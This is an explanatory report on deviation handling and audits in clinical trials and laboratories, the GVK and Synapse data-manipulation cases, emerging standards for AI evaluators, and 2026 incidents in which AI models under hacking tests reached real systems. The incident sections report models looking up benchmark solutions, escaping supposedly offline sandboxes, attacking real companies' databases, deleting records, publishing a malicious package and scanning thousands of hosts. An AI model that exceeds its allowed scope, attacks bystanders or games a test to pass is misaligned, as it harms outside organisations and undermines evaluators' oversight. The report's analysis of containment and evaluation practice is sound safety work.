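Someone has to notice a deviation before it can be reported. Hospital staff might notice it, or a monitor whom the sponsor sends to compare the hospital's records with the protocol. Staff at the sponsor's office could also spot the empty field in the trial database, probably sooner than a monitor who visits every few months. The FDA notes that people commonly discover deviations only after they have happened. The OECD suggests that laboratories also collect "near misses", in which something almost went wrong, because these can reveal a weakness before it does any damage.

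The investigator then has to make sure the participant is safe. He calls her in, tests her blood, and stops the drug if she meets the protocol's criteria for withdrawal. Paperwork should not delay this. In trials of medical devices, an investigator who departs from the plan in an emergency to protect someone has five working days to notify the sponsor and the ethics committee.

Next, someone records what the protocol required, what happened instead, when, and why. A useful record separates the facts from the explanation, since the first explanation may be wrong. It should also list the test as taking place in week seven. If the hospital entered the late result in the week-four field, the database would look complete and nobody could assess the effect of the delay.

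The investigator and the sponsor then assess that effect. The participant's liver may be fine, but the trial still lacks a measurement from week four, when damage might have shown up and then healed. One missing value among 500 participants hardly matters, but 50 missing values could make the drug look safer than it is.

This deviation is important because the hospital did not carry out a safety test. The FDA recommends that the protocol list in advance which kinds of deviation count as important, and that the list be extended as experience accumulates. Without such a list, the people who made the mistake might have to judge how serious it was. The sponsor also has to look at the minor deviations together. A few late visits are harmless, but if a hospital sees most of its patients late, it may be short of staff, and the sponsor can reclassify the deviations as important.

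In drug trials, the investigator should tell the sponsor about every deviation and highlight the important ones. The FDA recommends that he also send these to the ethics committee when he identifies them. At the end of the trial, the sponsor discusses the important deviations in its report to the FDA and lists the affected participants by hospital. It also submits a data file of all deviations that records whether it considered each one important. FDA reviewers can use this file to check the sponsor's classifications, which matters because the sponsor has an interest in calling deviations minor.

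The last stage is corrective and preventive action. Suppose the monitor finds two more missed tests at the same hospital. When similar deviations recur, the FDA recommends a root-cause analysis, and one common method is to keep asking why. The nurse did not order the test because it was not on her checklist. It was missing because the hospital was still using a checklist from an earlier version of the protocol, so retraining her would have achieved little.

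The OECD distinguishes between corrections, corrective actions and preventive actions. Testing the three participants late is a correction, because it deals with the fault itself. Replacing the old checklist is a corrective action, because it removes the cause of a fault that has occurred. If the sponsor finds that two other hospitals still have the old checklist but have not yet missed a test, replacing those is a preventive action. Someone should then check whether the change worked, both soon afterwards and in the longer term. Three months without a missed test is stronger evidence that it worked than a signed form confirming that the hospital has a new checklist.

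GLP does not require laboratories to have a system of this kind, and the OECD says inspectors cannot use the GLP Principles to enforce one. A laboratory that has dealt with a deviation in one study need not look for the same weakness in its other studies, unless a computer system is at fault. In clinical trials, the FDA recommends that a sponsor consider closing a site if important deviations keep recurring despite attempts to fix them.

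### How common deviations are

Deviations are normal even in well-funded trials. Kenneth Getz and colleagues at Tufts University reported in 2022 that the average phase II trial, a mid-sized test of whether a drug works, had 75 deviations. The average phase III trial, the larger kind that usually comes before approval, had 119. The deviations affected nearly a third of the participants in each trial.

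These numbers are hard to interpret because they depend on how carefully people look and what they count. A hospital that reports no deviations in two years may be excellent, or it may not be writing them down. A sponsor that rewarded its contractors for low counts would therefore mostly encourage them to report less.

Some deviations result from the protocol's design. If it requires a visit on exactly the 28th day, some participants will miss it because of a public holiday. The FDA recommends that sponsors allow flexible time frames where the exact day does not matter, reduce unnecessary procedures, and seek advice from investigators and potential participants while designing the trial. But a protocol that allows almost anything will produce few deviations, and readers will learn little from it about what was done. The FDA's solution is to identify the elements that are critical to safety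 and data quality, then concentrate training and monitoring on those.

### Audits before, during and for cause

Deviation reports contain only what the contractor noticed and chose to write down. To find the rest, the sponsor can send auditors. The OECD defines an audit as an organised check of facilities, activities and documents, with a prompt report of the findings. Monitors follow a trial as it runs, whereas auditors should be independent of it and also examine whether the monitoring works.

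Before signing a contract, a sponsor can audit the contractor's general ability to do the work. Auditors look at staff qualifications, written procedures, equipment, computer systems, the archive and the quality assurance unit. For studies at several sites, the OECD also wants the organisers to consider whether each site is commercially viable and how easily they can communicate with it. Organisers who choose a laboratory outside any national GLP inspection programme must document why. Because the study has not begun, auditors can read the procedure for handling blood samples, for example, but can't see whether staff will follow it.

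During the study, auditors can compare the protocol with what people are doing. They might take twenty participants and check their consent forms, their doses and the amount of drug left in the storeroom. They might also pick a number in the database and trace it back through every correction to the original measurement. They read the deviation records too, and look for deviations that nobody recorded. If they find an unreported late blood test, they have found a problem with the hospital's reporting as well as with the test. But auditors see only a sample, and the contractor usually knows when they are coming.

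A for-cause audit starts from a specific suspicion, such as a complaint from an employee or results that are too regular to be real. Auditors may give little or no notice. They examine the suspected problem in depth, using original files, computer logs and separate interviews with staff. If they confirm it, they need to check other studies by the same people, including studies for other sponsors if they can get access. A single sponsor often can't get that access, because the contractor owes its other customers confidentiality, but a regulator usually has wider powers.

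### GVK Biosciences and Synapse Labs

The cases of two Indian contractors show how much ordinary checks can miss. Both ran bioequivalence studies, in which healthy volunteers take a generic drug and the original, and laboratories compare how much of each reaches the blood. To sell a generic in Europe, a company can rely on such a study instead of repeating the original drug's large trials.

In May 2014 inspectors from the French medicines agency visited GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad. They found that staff had manipulated electrocardiograms in nine studies over at least five years. Recordings filed under different volunteers' names appeared to come from the same person.

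The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then reviewed more than 1,000 products tested at the site, counting each form and strength of a medicine separately. In January 2015 it recommended suspending about 700 of them, while more than 300 had enough evidence from elsewhere to stay on sale. The European Commission made the suspensions binding that July. The EMA had no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective, and the manipulated electrocardiograms were not needed to show bioequivalence. But the manipulation was systematic and involved several staff, so the agency no longer trusted the site's other data. The Indian government objected strongly and postponed trade talks with the European Union.

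Any sponsor or regulator that audited the site during those five years either missed the manipulation or failed to stop it. The likely reason is that each electrocardiogram looked normal. An auditor who checked that every volunteer had one, with the right name and date, would have found nothing wrong. Only someone who compared the recordings with each other could have seen the fault, and auditors have no particular reason to do that in a routine audit.

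The Spanish medicines agency inspected Synapse Labs in Pune and found irregularities in the study data, along with inadequate documentation and computer systems for managing the data. The EMA began a review in July 2023 and recommended in December that countries suspend around 400 generic medicines. It confirmed the recommendation in March 2024, after some of the companies had asked it to reconsider. In June 2024 the FDA told companies that had relied on Synapse's studies for American approvals to repeat those studies at another laboratory.

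In both cases government inspectors exposed the problems, although the sponsors had hired the contractors and had a duty to oversee them. The sponsors also stood to gain from having their products approved, and each knew mainly about its own studies. Deviation reports could not have helped much at GVK, because staff who filed one person's heartbeat recordings under several names were unlikely to report doing so.

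## From 2023 to mid-2026: the first standards for AI evaluators

In 2024, when outside testing of AI models was still new, *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discussed which systems to test, when to test them, and how to keep the testing safe and secure. AISI published it to start an open conversation and did not intend it as "robust recommendations". AISI's priorities at the time included chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, and systems that act autonomously.

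By July 2026 companies, non-profits and governments had written a good deal more. Much of it concerned what outside evaluators should be allowed to see and what they should publish. It also included detailed advice on running tests, but that advice was mostly about getting an accurate score and dealt only briefly with protecting other people's computers.

### What evaluators should report

Developers usually publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations in a report that accompanies the new model. These reports often leave out basic details. For example, in its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a published biology test, that it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The harder version may well be better, but outsiders can interpret the score only if the company documents the change.

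To fix this, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies and proposed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. A report that meets the standard gives the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. It explains how the graders worked and compares the model with human experts, or says why not. It also describes what evidence would have overturned the company's conclusions and whether the company registered those conditions beforehand. If a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer can show it to an independent body such as AISI and publish that body's statement instead.

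McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations, so a company could answer every question on the checklist after a badly run test. The checklist has no question about network rules, what the evaluators did when a run failed, or whether the model touched anything outside its task. These omissions are understandable because a model answering biology questions has little opportunity to break into anything. But McCaslin and colleagues thought the standard would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity, where the missing questions matter much more. GLP, by comparison, requires the final report to describe all circumstances that may have affected the data.

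Another proposal, *Audit Cards* (2025), comes closer to quality assurance. It lists six things that an evaluator should report and justify: who the auditor is, the scope of the evaluation, the methods, the resources available, the integrity of the process, and the mechanisms for reviewing it, such as audit trails and peer review. An evaluator that reported the last two items would at least have to disclose if nobody had reviewed its work.

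*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, gives a shorter minimum list: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits on interpreting the results. It also recommends that evaluators publish as much as possible by default.

The widest attempt to get experts to agree on such practices came from Evals-Consensus. The group issued its first guidance in mid-2026, after a public consultation and a Delphi survey, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). In a Delphi survey, experts rate statements over several rounds and see the group's answers before each new round. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a systematic literature review that was the starting point for a Delphi survey. Two reviewers worked on every step of the review, but it favoured highly cited work and may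 have missed less established views.

This is probably the same survey in which experts reportedly rated 32 candidate practices and agreed on 27. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report AI evaluations in general, so the experts' agreement is weak evidence that they would also agree on how to contain a hacking test.

### Access to the model and independence from the developer

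Outside evaluators typically get limited access to the model, limited technical information and little time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, expects developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but describes that access only in general terms. Researchers have responded by proposing a set of access levels that correspond to the code's different standards. Evaluators who find nothing dangerous could then use this common scale to report how much access they had.

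Appendix 3 of the code also requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, meaning that the result should follow from the test, apply to conditions outside it, and come out the same when someone repeats it. The extra initial access in Zero Energy was a problem of this sort. But a test can meet all three requirements and still harm a bystander. For example, if a model reliably breaks into a real company's server through the same open port, the result is realistic and reproducible.

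The European Commission has also drafted rules for access to models under the AI Act. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed a draft that would extend access to include model weights, the hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that a company gives its employees. The group argues that tests through an ordinary programming interface can miss some serious risks. That seems right, but wider access also makes the evaluator's own security more important, because the evaluator may then run the model on its own machines without the developer's filters.

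A separate proposal would have auditors use confidential information to check AI developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would state how rigorous each audit was on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited system audit, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The levels would not show whether an evaluator had set up its own sandbox correctly, so an evaluator's test could still attack another company's server even if the developer's audit had a high assurance level.

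The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives the industry's view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It describes what its members do or are considering, without prescribing standards. Outside assessors can confirm the developer's tests, apply different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks.

Confirmation may mean rerunning some tests, usually those whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. This can reveal errors in the original code, or scores that depend on small changes in a prompt. The assessor needs almost the same version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, which are often hard to get. An easier option is to review the method on paper. A reviewer might ask whether a capture-the-flag task tests real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles. The Frontier Model Forum warns that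 this approach "cannot catch implementation errors or runtime issues". For example, even an excellent reviewer could approve the plan for a test that later reached the internet because someone copied a network rule wrongly.

The Forum treats the outside assessor as a check on the developer. But its warning applies equally to the assessor's own tests, because a paper review that can't find a developer's runtime faults can't find the assessor's either.

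Some third-party evaluators have written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, and its full title refers to "minimum operating conditions". Two of these conditions are that the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest.

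Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that these rules have large gaps. On the checklist, evaluators state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. They can truthfully answer no even if a team member left one of those companies last month or is negotiating a job there. At METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one member of the team that assessed Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist still recorded "No". By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

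Ownership is another gap. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from serving as an assessor because of it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that no public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

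The criticism of the employment question is fair, and a longer period would be easy to add. But independence from the developer protects against only one kind of error, and even an evaluator with no ties to the industry can make others, such as misconfiguring a firewall.

### Instructions for running a test

The most detailed instructions for third-party evaluators came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network started with a shorter list of agreed practices and open questions, which NIST announced in February 2026 in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. Its members agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models. According to UK AISI, they had not settled how to do this, including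 for agents, which use tools and act over many steps.

UK AISI (2026) reported that the network completed its first full guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. OpenAI had disclosed one of the year's incidents two days before the announcement, so the document is very unlikely to address it.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for organisations that use existing automated evaluations, in which a program or another language model scores the answers. It excludes tests of agents, though the network thinks that many of the practices apply to them. It refers readers to other texts on agent reliability, scaffold design and sandbox configuration, including NIST AI 800-2 (a draft guide from the American standards institute) and METR's example protocol for agent evaluations. An evaluator preparing a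 hacking test would have had to combine several documents, because the newest one did not cover the most dangerous part of the work.

Under the network's guidance, an evaluator first decides what to measure and why. The evaluator then designs a protocol, the network's term for all the operational procedures of an evaluation, such as the choice of tasks, the prompts and the scoring. Three principles, taken partly from NIST AI 800-2, guide these choices: results should be comparable between models, conditions should resemble real use where possible, and the cost should be reasonable.

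The first two can conflict. If every model gets the same prompt, a model that happens to respond badly to it will look less capable than it is. The network therefore wants evaluators always to score models the same way, but lets them use different prompts when they want to find out the most a model can do.

If an evaluator tries 40 prompts on the same tasks and reports the highest score, that score is probably partly luck. The network suggests dividing the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators use two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, 70 to 80 percent to tune the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final result. They should not look at the last set while tuning. Like a GLP protocol, this limits what people can do after they have seen the results. The method suits AISI's short cyber tasks better than Zero Energy, a single large network that can't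 easily be divided.

### Recording the set-up

The network asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company that served the model, all relevant settings and the exact version of the test code. Evaluators should label each log as coming from a debugging run, a tuning run or the final test. Without labels, an evaluator could accidentally count a practice run in the results, or deliberately leave out a bad final run by calling it practice.

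Evaluators should also document whether safeguards were on or off and why, along with any attempts to bypass them. They have to check how the model is served, because a provider may compress it or give it a shorter context window, which can lower its scores. The network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences.

These instructions are useful, but they describe the model and the software in more detail than the machines and computer networks around them. The network recommends small trial runs before the full test to find bugs and check that the logs are complete. A small run would probably reveal a broken tool, but it could easily miss the open port in the earlier example.

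Even specialists can be unsure how their test environment compares with other people's. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's counterpart to AISI, had been running the SWE-bench Verified benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it offline. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either setting, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading transcripts that others had posted.

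### Cheating and the limits of a task

In 2025, while searching its evaluation logs for cheating, CAISI found that part of the problem lay in its own instructions. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, it had not forbidden models to look up flags or published solutions online. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular known flaw, it had not said that the model must use that flaw. A model could therefore pass by crashing the target with a generic flood of traffic, without the skill the test was meant to measure.

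Other rules were too strict. CAISI had forbidden models to look up any additional information about the flaw, although it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable, since a human researcher would do the same. The revised rules allow models to download the source code, forbid published exploits and detailed analyses, and state that an attack through any other route will count as a failure. CAISI recommends that the instructions include every rule evaluators intend to enforce and no others. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed the transcripts.

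That review relies on other AI models, because people can't read thousands of long transcripts and spot checks may miss rare behaviour. CAISI started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, then had people examine the flagged cases and refine the criteria. The reviewers gave the message number for each finding so that a person could go straight to it. They performed better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of both cheating and acceptable behaviour. CAISI also combined the judgements of several models, because each sometimes made mistakes.

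Evaluators can remove the affected runs afterwards if cheating is rare, but CAISI suggests automatically scoring any run that breaks the rules as a failure if cheating is common. This makes the score fair, but it doesn't protect the owner of a server that a model wrongly attacks, because the run is scored after the attack has happened.

### Containment

Preventing cheating was also the main reason these texts gave for restricting internet access. The network's suggested remedies for models that exploit loopholes include disabling internet access where it is not essential and sandboxing environments carefully. The network mentions only in its glossary that sandboxes reduce security risks.

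Under CAISI's more specific policy, coding tests run fully offline, while cyber tests let models install software packages and visit approved domains. CAISI based this policy on how models had used the internet. They most often installed packages, and on hacking tasks they also consulted documentation, reference sheets and a public database of factored numbers. CAISI accepts that for some tasks full internet access may be necessary, or may be the most realistic way to find the limit of a model's ability.

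A rule that stops a model from looking up the answer will often also stop it from attacking outsiders' computers, but the two aims can require different settings. To prevent cheating, an evaluator might block only a few websites that publish solutions. That could be enough to protect the score, but it would leave almost every other computer exposed. To protect outsiders, the evaluator would have to block everything by default, allow the few connections that the task needs, and check that the block works.

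The tools for this already existed. CAISI points out that Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, has a sandbox that lets evaluators specify which domains a model may reach, and AISI had separate guidelines on sandboxing. The network's document, however, has no step for watching a run live, stopping it, or warning an organisation whose systems a model has entered, though multiple-choice tests don't need one.

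### Departures from the plan

The network's guidance on recording changes is closer to the laboratory rules. Whenever evaluators adjust a prompt or setting, they should document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. When they find a bug or other fault, they should document it, assess whether to repeat the affected runs, and record what they did about it. They should also sort failures into categories to see patterns and improve the protocol.

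These rules would help with the earlier example of the colleague who restarted a crashed run with double the token budget. The settings belong in the log and the change needs an explanation, but he could write that explanation himself and carry on. The network does not ask anyone to approve a change before it takes effect, or distinguish an approved amendment from a deviation. It also has no criteria for which departures are important. Under its guidance, a fault matters because of its effect on the results, whereas ICH also considers the safety of participants.

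Departures are also hard to identify without a fixed plan. The network's glossary defines preregistration as writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before work with the model begins, and calls it best practice. A preregistered plan would give an inspector something to compare the runs with, but the step-by-step guidance in the main text does not include preregistration.

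### Who checks the evaluator

The network wants people to compare automated graders and transcript scanners with human judgements on a representative sample. The team that runs the test can do this quality control itself. The network also expects good documentation to help with internal quality assurance and outside review, but it does not require such assurance or review. The OECD calls for laboratories to have an inspector separate from the test team, but neither the network nor CAISI calls for one in AI evaluations.

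CAISI relies more on openness. After people discovered that a project's change history could give away the solution in SWE-bench, they used published logs to work out, without any site visits, how much this loophole had affected earlier results. Publishing logs works less well for dangerous-capability evaluations, because a transcript may contain a working exploit or a developer's secrets. In such cases CAISI suggests publishing the configuration and the method of review instead. Readers can then judge whether the procedure was sensible, but they have to take the evaluator's word that it was followed.

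Cost is another obstacle. The network acknowledged that many third-party evaluators have limited resources, but it did not specify which of its practices they should carry out first.

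## January to July 2026: contractor-run tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, during one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with the models' usual refusals reduced. The test machines could install software packages through an internal server but had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, broke in and took the solutions from its production database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion.

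Anthropic responded on 23 July by starting a search of the records of its own hacking tests. Within a day it found that Claude models had also broken into real organisations, without having to defeat any barrier first. The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online.

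### What the developers disclosed

OpenAI, Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents in Irregular's environments. The table combines Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) with Anthropic's September reassessment and OpenAI's statement of 4 August (2026). The details about Meta come from Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026), and those about Google come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). All dates are in 2026.

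| Developer and model | Date of run | Discovery | Disclosure | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August, by Anthropic | 9 September | Third parties' systems |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Between April and July | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July | One company's credentials and production database |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Between April and July | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July | 15 systems that ran its code, including a security company's |
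| Anthropic, internal research model | Between April and July | 24 July, by Anthropic | 30 July | One company's online application |
| OpenAI, unnamed model | Not given | 29 July, through Irregular | 4 August | One website and its data |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Not given | Late July, through Irregular | 5 August | One outside company's service |
| Google, Gemini | May | Late July, through Irregular | 18 September | Three companies' systems |

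Irregular learned of the fault on 27 July from Anthropic, a customer, and told OpenAI two days later. By then some of the intrusions were months old. Anthropic did not find the January intrusion until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Two of the three affected organisations in Anthropic's July report had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

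Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage in that report. In four runs of the same task, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In its September reassessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, neither of which it had mentioned in July.

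Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into its database.

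The internal research model could not reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the system as unrelated to the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has examined that incident less closely, but its preliminary view is that the incident was no worse than the other three.

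OpenAI's model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target. It got in through a basic flaw, then found and used credentials to operate the site. When OpenAI published its statement, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data but had not finished its audit.

Meta disclosed much less about its incident, in which Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. It confirmed the incident after a report in The Information, and its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026). The machine-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) also mentions changes to the other company's systems, but Meta's short statement does not. Two days after the disclosure, US senator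 Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's containment, its detection of unusual activity, and who could authorise reduced safeguards during a test.

Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one company's system. In the other two cases, it used credentials it found in a public repository. It reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google contacted the three companies but did not tell the public until The Wall Street Journal asked. Google considered disclosure unnecessary because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites*).

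Gemini stopped only after it had entered a real system. Google's reasons also concern the model's behaviour, but the fault was in the test environment, and other evaluators could have learned from it even if Gemini had behaved perfectly.

The total number of organisations the models broke into is unclear. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post-mortem of 14 August, models from several customers attacked the same little-known domain, so one company may appear in several rows of the table.

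### How the tests got out

Anthropic's prompts falsely described a simulation without internet access, and OpenAI's models were also falsely told that they were offline. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so a model that came across a real server had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first thought that this false belief explained most of what happened, but in September it put more of the blame on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. It also thinks that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had told them they were online.

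Anthropic describes the cause both as a misconfiguration and as a misunderstanding with Irregular, which would need different remedies. In a misconfiguration, both companies want the machines offline but somebody sets them up wrongly. Testing the connection before the first run would catch that mistake. The same test might not catch a misunderstanding in which the developer expects the machines to be offline and the contractor expects them to be online, because the contractor's engineer could see a working connection as correct and start the run.

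*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that the sandbox had internet access to make the results realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. By this account, each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. OpenAI, however, says that the tests were supposed to be isolated from the internet, and Irregular told The Wall Street Journal much the same about Gemini. The named companies have a reason to prefer the word "misconfiguration", which sounds like one engineer's mistake, but the source may have had an interest in the matter too. A written description of the network, agreed by both sides before the runs, would have shown whether internet access was intended. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up and assumptions with its customers.

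The companies also disagree about how clear the task's limits were. According to Anthropic, none of the prompts in its four incidents stated which systems were in scope or restricted where the model could look for the flag. Irregular emphasises that its instructions gave the target's name and internal network addresses, and that nobody told the models to attack the real domain. Both accounts can be true, since instructions can include a target's address without forbidding the model to look elsewhere. CAISI had found the same weakness in its own hacking tasks in 2025. Anthropic now thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

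The shared name was a separate mistake. Irregular normally checks that an invented company doesn't have the same name as a real company or website. It says it missed this one because the domain was not widely known, but that is a weak excuse, because an automatic lookup can find a domain that few people have heard of. Irregular also notes that someone can register a matching domain after the check, which is a good reason for its plan to repeat the check before every run. The site also lacked several common security measures, so it was easy for most leading models to exploit once they had reached it.

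In the four runs of Opus 4.7 and the research model's run, the models looked for other targets because they could not reach the one they were supposed to attack. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which gave a model with a broken task plenty of time to try something else. An unreachable target is an environment fault even on a properly offline machine, because the model will fail and the evaluator may conclude that it lacks the ability. A short check that the target responds would have exposed the problem before the run, but Irregular's post-mortem does not discuss unreachable targets.

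Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said in its first disclosure whether the affected runs had counted towards a score. An evaluator would need to decide whether to count such runs even if they had caused no damage outside the test.

Anthropic acknowledges that carefully testing every path to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It adds that both companies could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic also says the filters on the public versions of its models would have blocked the attacks, but the models in these tests ran without them, so the only safeguard was the containment, which nobody had verified.

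### One scenario or several

Irregular says in its post-mortem that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario". In that scenario, the model played a malicious employee of a medium-sized company who wanted sensitive data from a production database. It had to explore the company's network, find and use private keys, extract the data and try to avoid detection. Irregular says that all the disclosures after 30 July concern the same underlying issue rather than separate incidents.

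Anthropic, however, says that each of its first three incidents had a different fictional scenario. The January incident involved another task, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The causes also differed. The name collision explains why Opus 4.7 attacked a particular company, but Mythos 5 published its package because of a document it found in another fictional company's environment. The research model scanned the internet for something to attack.

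The most likely explanation is that the companies are counting different things. Irregular says it will mainly discuss Anthropic's first incident, the one with the shared name, and several customers ran that scenario. Its claim about a single scenario may be right for those runs, but if Anthropic's account is accurate, at least four scenarios must have had the open internet connection.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) places the incidents in May and in the same tests. This matches Google's account, but Anthropic's incidents date back to January and April.

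The scenario with the shared name might explain how a model got into one wrong company, but it doesn't easily explain how Gemini got into three. Irregular mentions only one case in which a model moved on to a different site, which had a somewhat similar name and credentials that somebody had posted publicly.

Irregular could repair a fault in one scenario by withdrawing that scenario and choosing a new name, but if several scenarios shared the same faulty network settings, it had to check every environment that used them. Irregular says it disabled "the affected evaluation" and reviewed the relevant logs. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), by 7 August the company had also cut off internet access for all the models it tested, and it did not plan to restore access until it had a new process for containing them. That was a sensible response to a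 fault of unknown extent, and it suggests that Irregular did not think the problem was confined to one task.

Constantin argues that the incidents' shared cause, one badly configured environment, makes them a problem of managing a supplier. If four developers had each lost control of a model, the incidents would mainly be evidence about the models' abilities. This argument is mostly right about how the models got online, but it explains less about what they did there, because they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on, while Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation.

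Sharing a supplier also made the fault harder for each developer to see. Irregular worked for all four developers, but each knew mainly about its own tests, as was the case for customers of GVK and Synapse. On 7 August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem had affected any customers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular later said that it had told all the relevant developers in late July, which would include Google.

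A week after declining to answer, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post-mortem to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google did not comment publicly until five weeks after that. Later in the post, Irregular said more cautiously that it had waited for "some of the relevant parties". Confidentiality may have kept Irregular from naming Google, but readers of the post would reasonably have concluded that there was no fourth developer.

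### Irregular's defence and its critics

Irregular defends itself partly by citing its working conditions. Testing a model before release typically takes at least thousands of simulations, because the evaluator also runs at least one older model for comparison. Developers usually expect results within about 48 to 72 hours. A single 34-hour run would take nearly half of the longer period, so many runs have to happen at the same time, and no team could read them all in real time.

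The deadline is a good explanation for the lack of live human supervision but a much weaker one for the open connection, because an engineer can test the network once per configuration before the runs begin, however many runs there are.

Irregular also reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run and after hundreds of exchanges. Anthropic's early count of six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is consistent with that rate, although the total may include runs outside Irregular's environments.

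Irregular runs so many simulations that even this low rate can lead to incidents. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 and the runs were independent, a test with 5,000 simulations would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one incident. After ten tests of that size, an incident would be almost certain. The rate is also an average across tasks that differ widely, since four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same task. Spot checks of the transcripts would probably have missed a problem this rare.

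Monitoring the logs is difficult too, according to Irregular, because the models are supposed to be attacking things. Ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do, so a real intrusion is hard to pick out from thousands of permitted ones. But if a test is meant to be offline, any successful connection to an outside address is a fault, and an alarm for outgoing traffic could detect it without analysing the attack. This is harder when the evaluator allows some internet access, because somebody then has to decide which connections are acceptable.

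Irregular calls the internet access in these runs unintentional, but argues that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, since real attackers use the internet. These positions are consistent, and CAISI had taken a similar view. But the argument doesn't apply well to these incidents, because the models were told they had no internet access. One of them then scanned thousands of outside systems and another published software, so the controls cannot have been tight.

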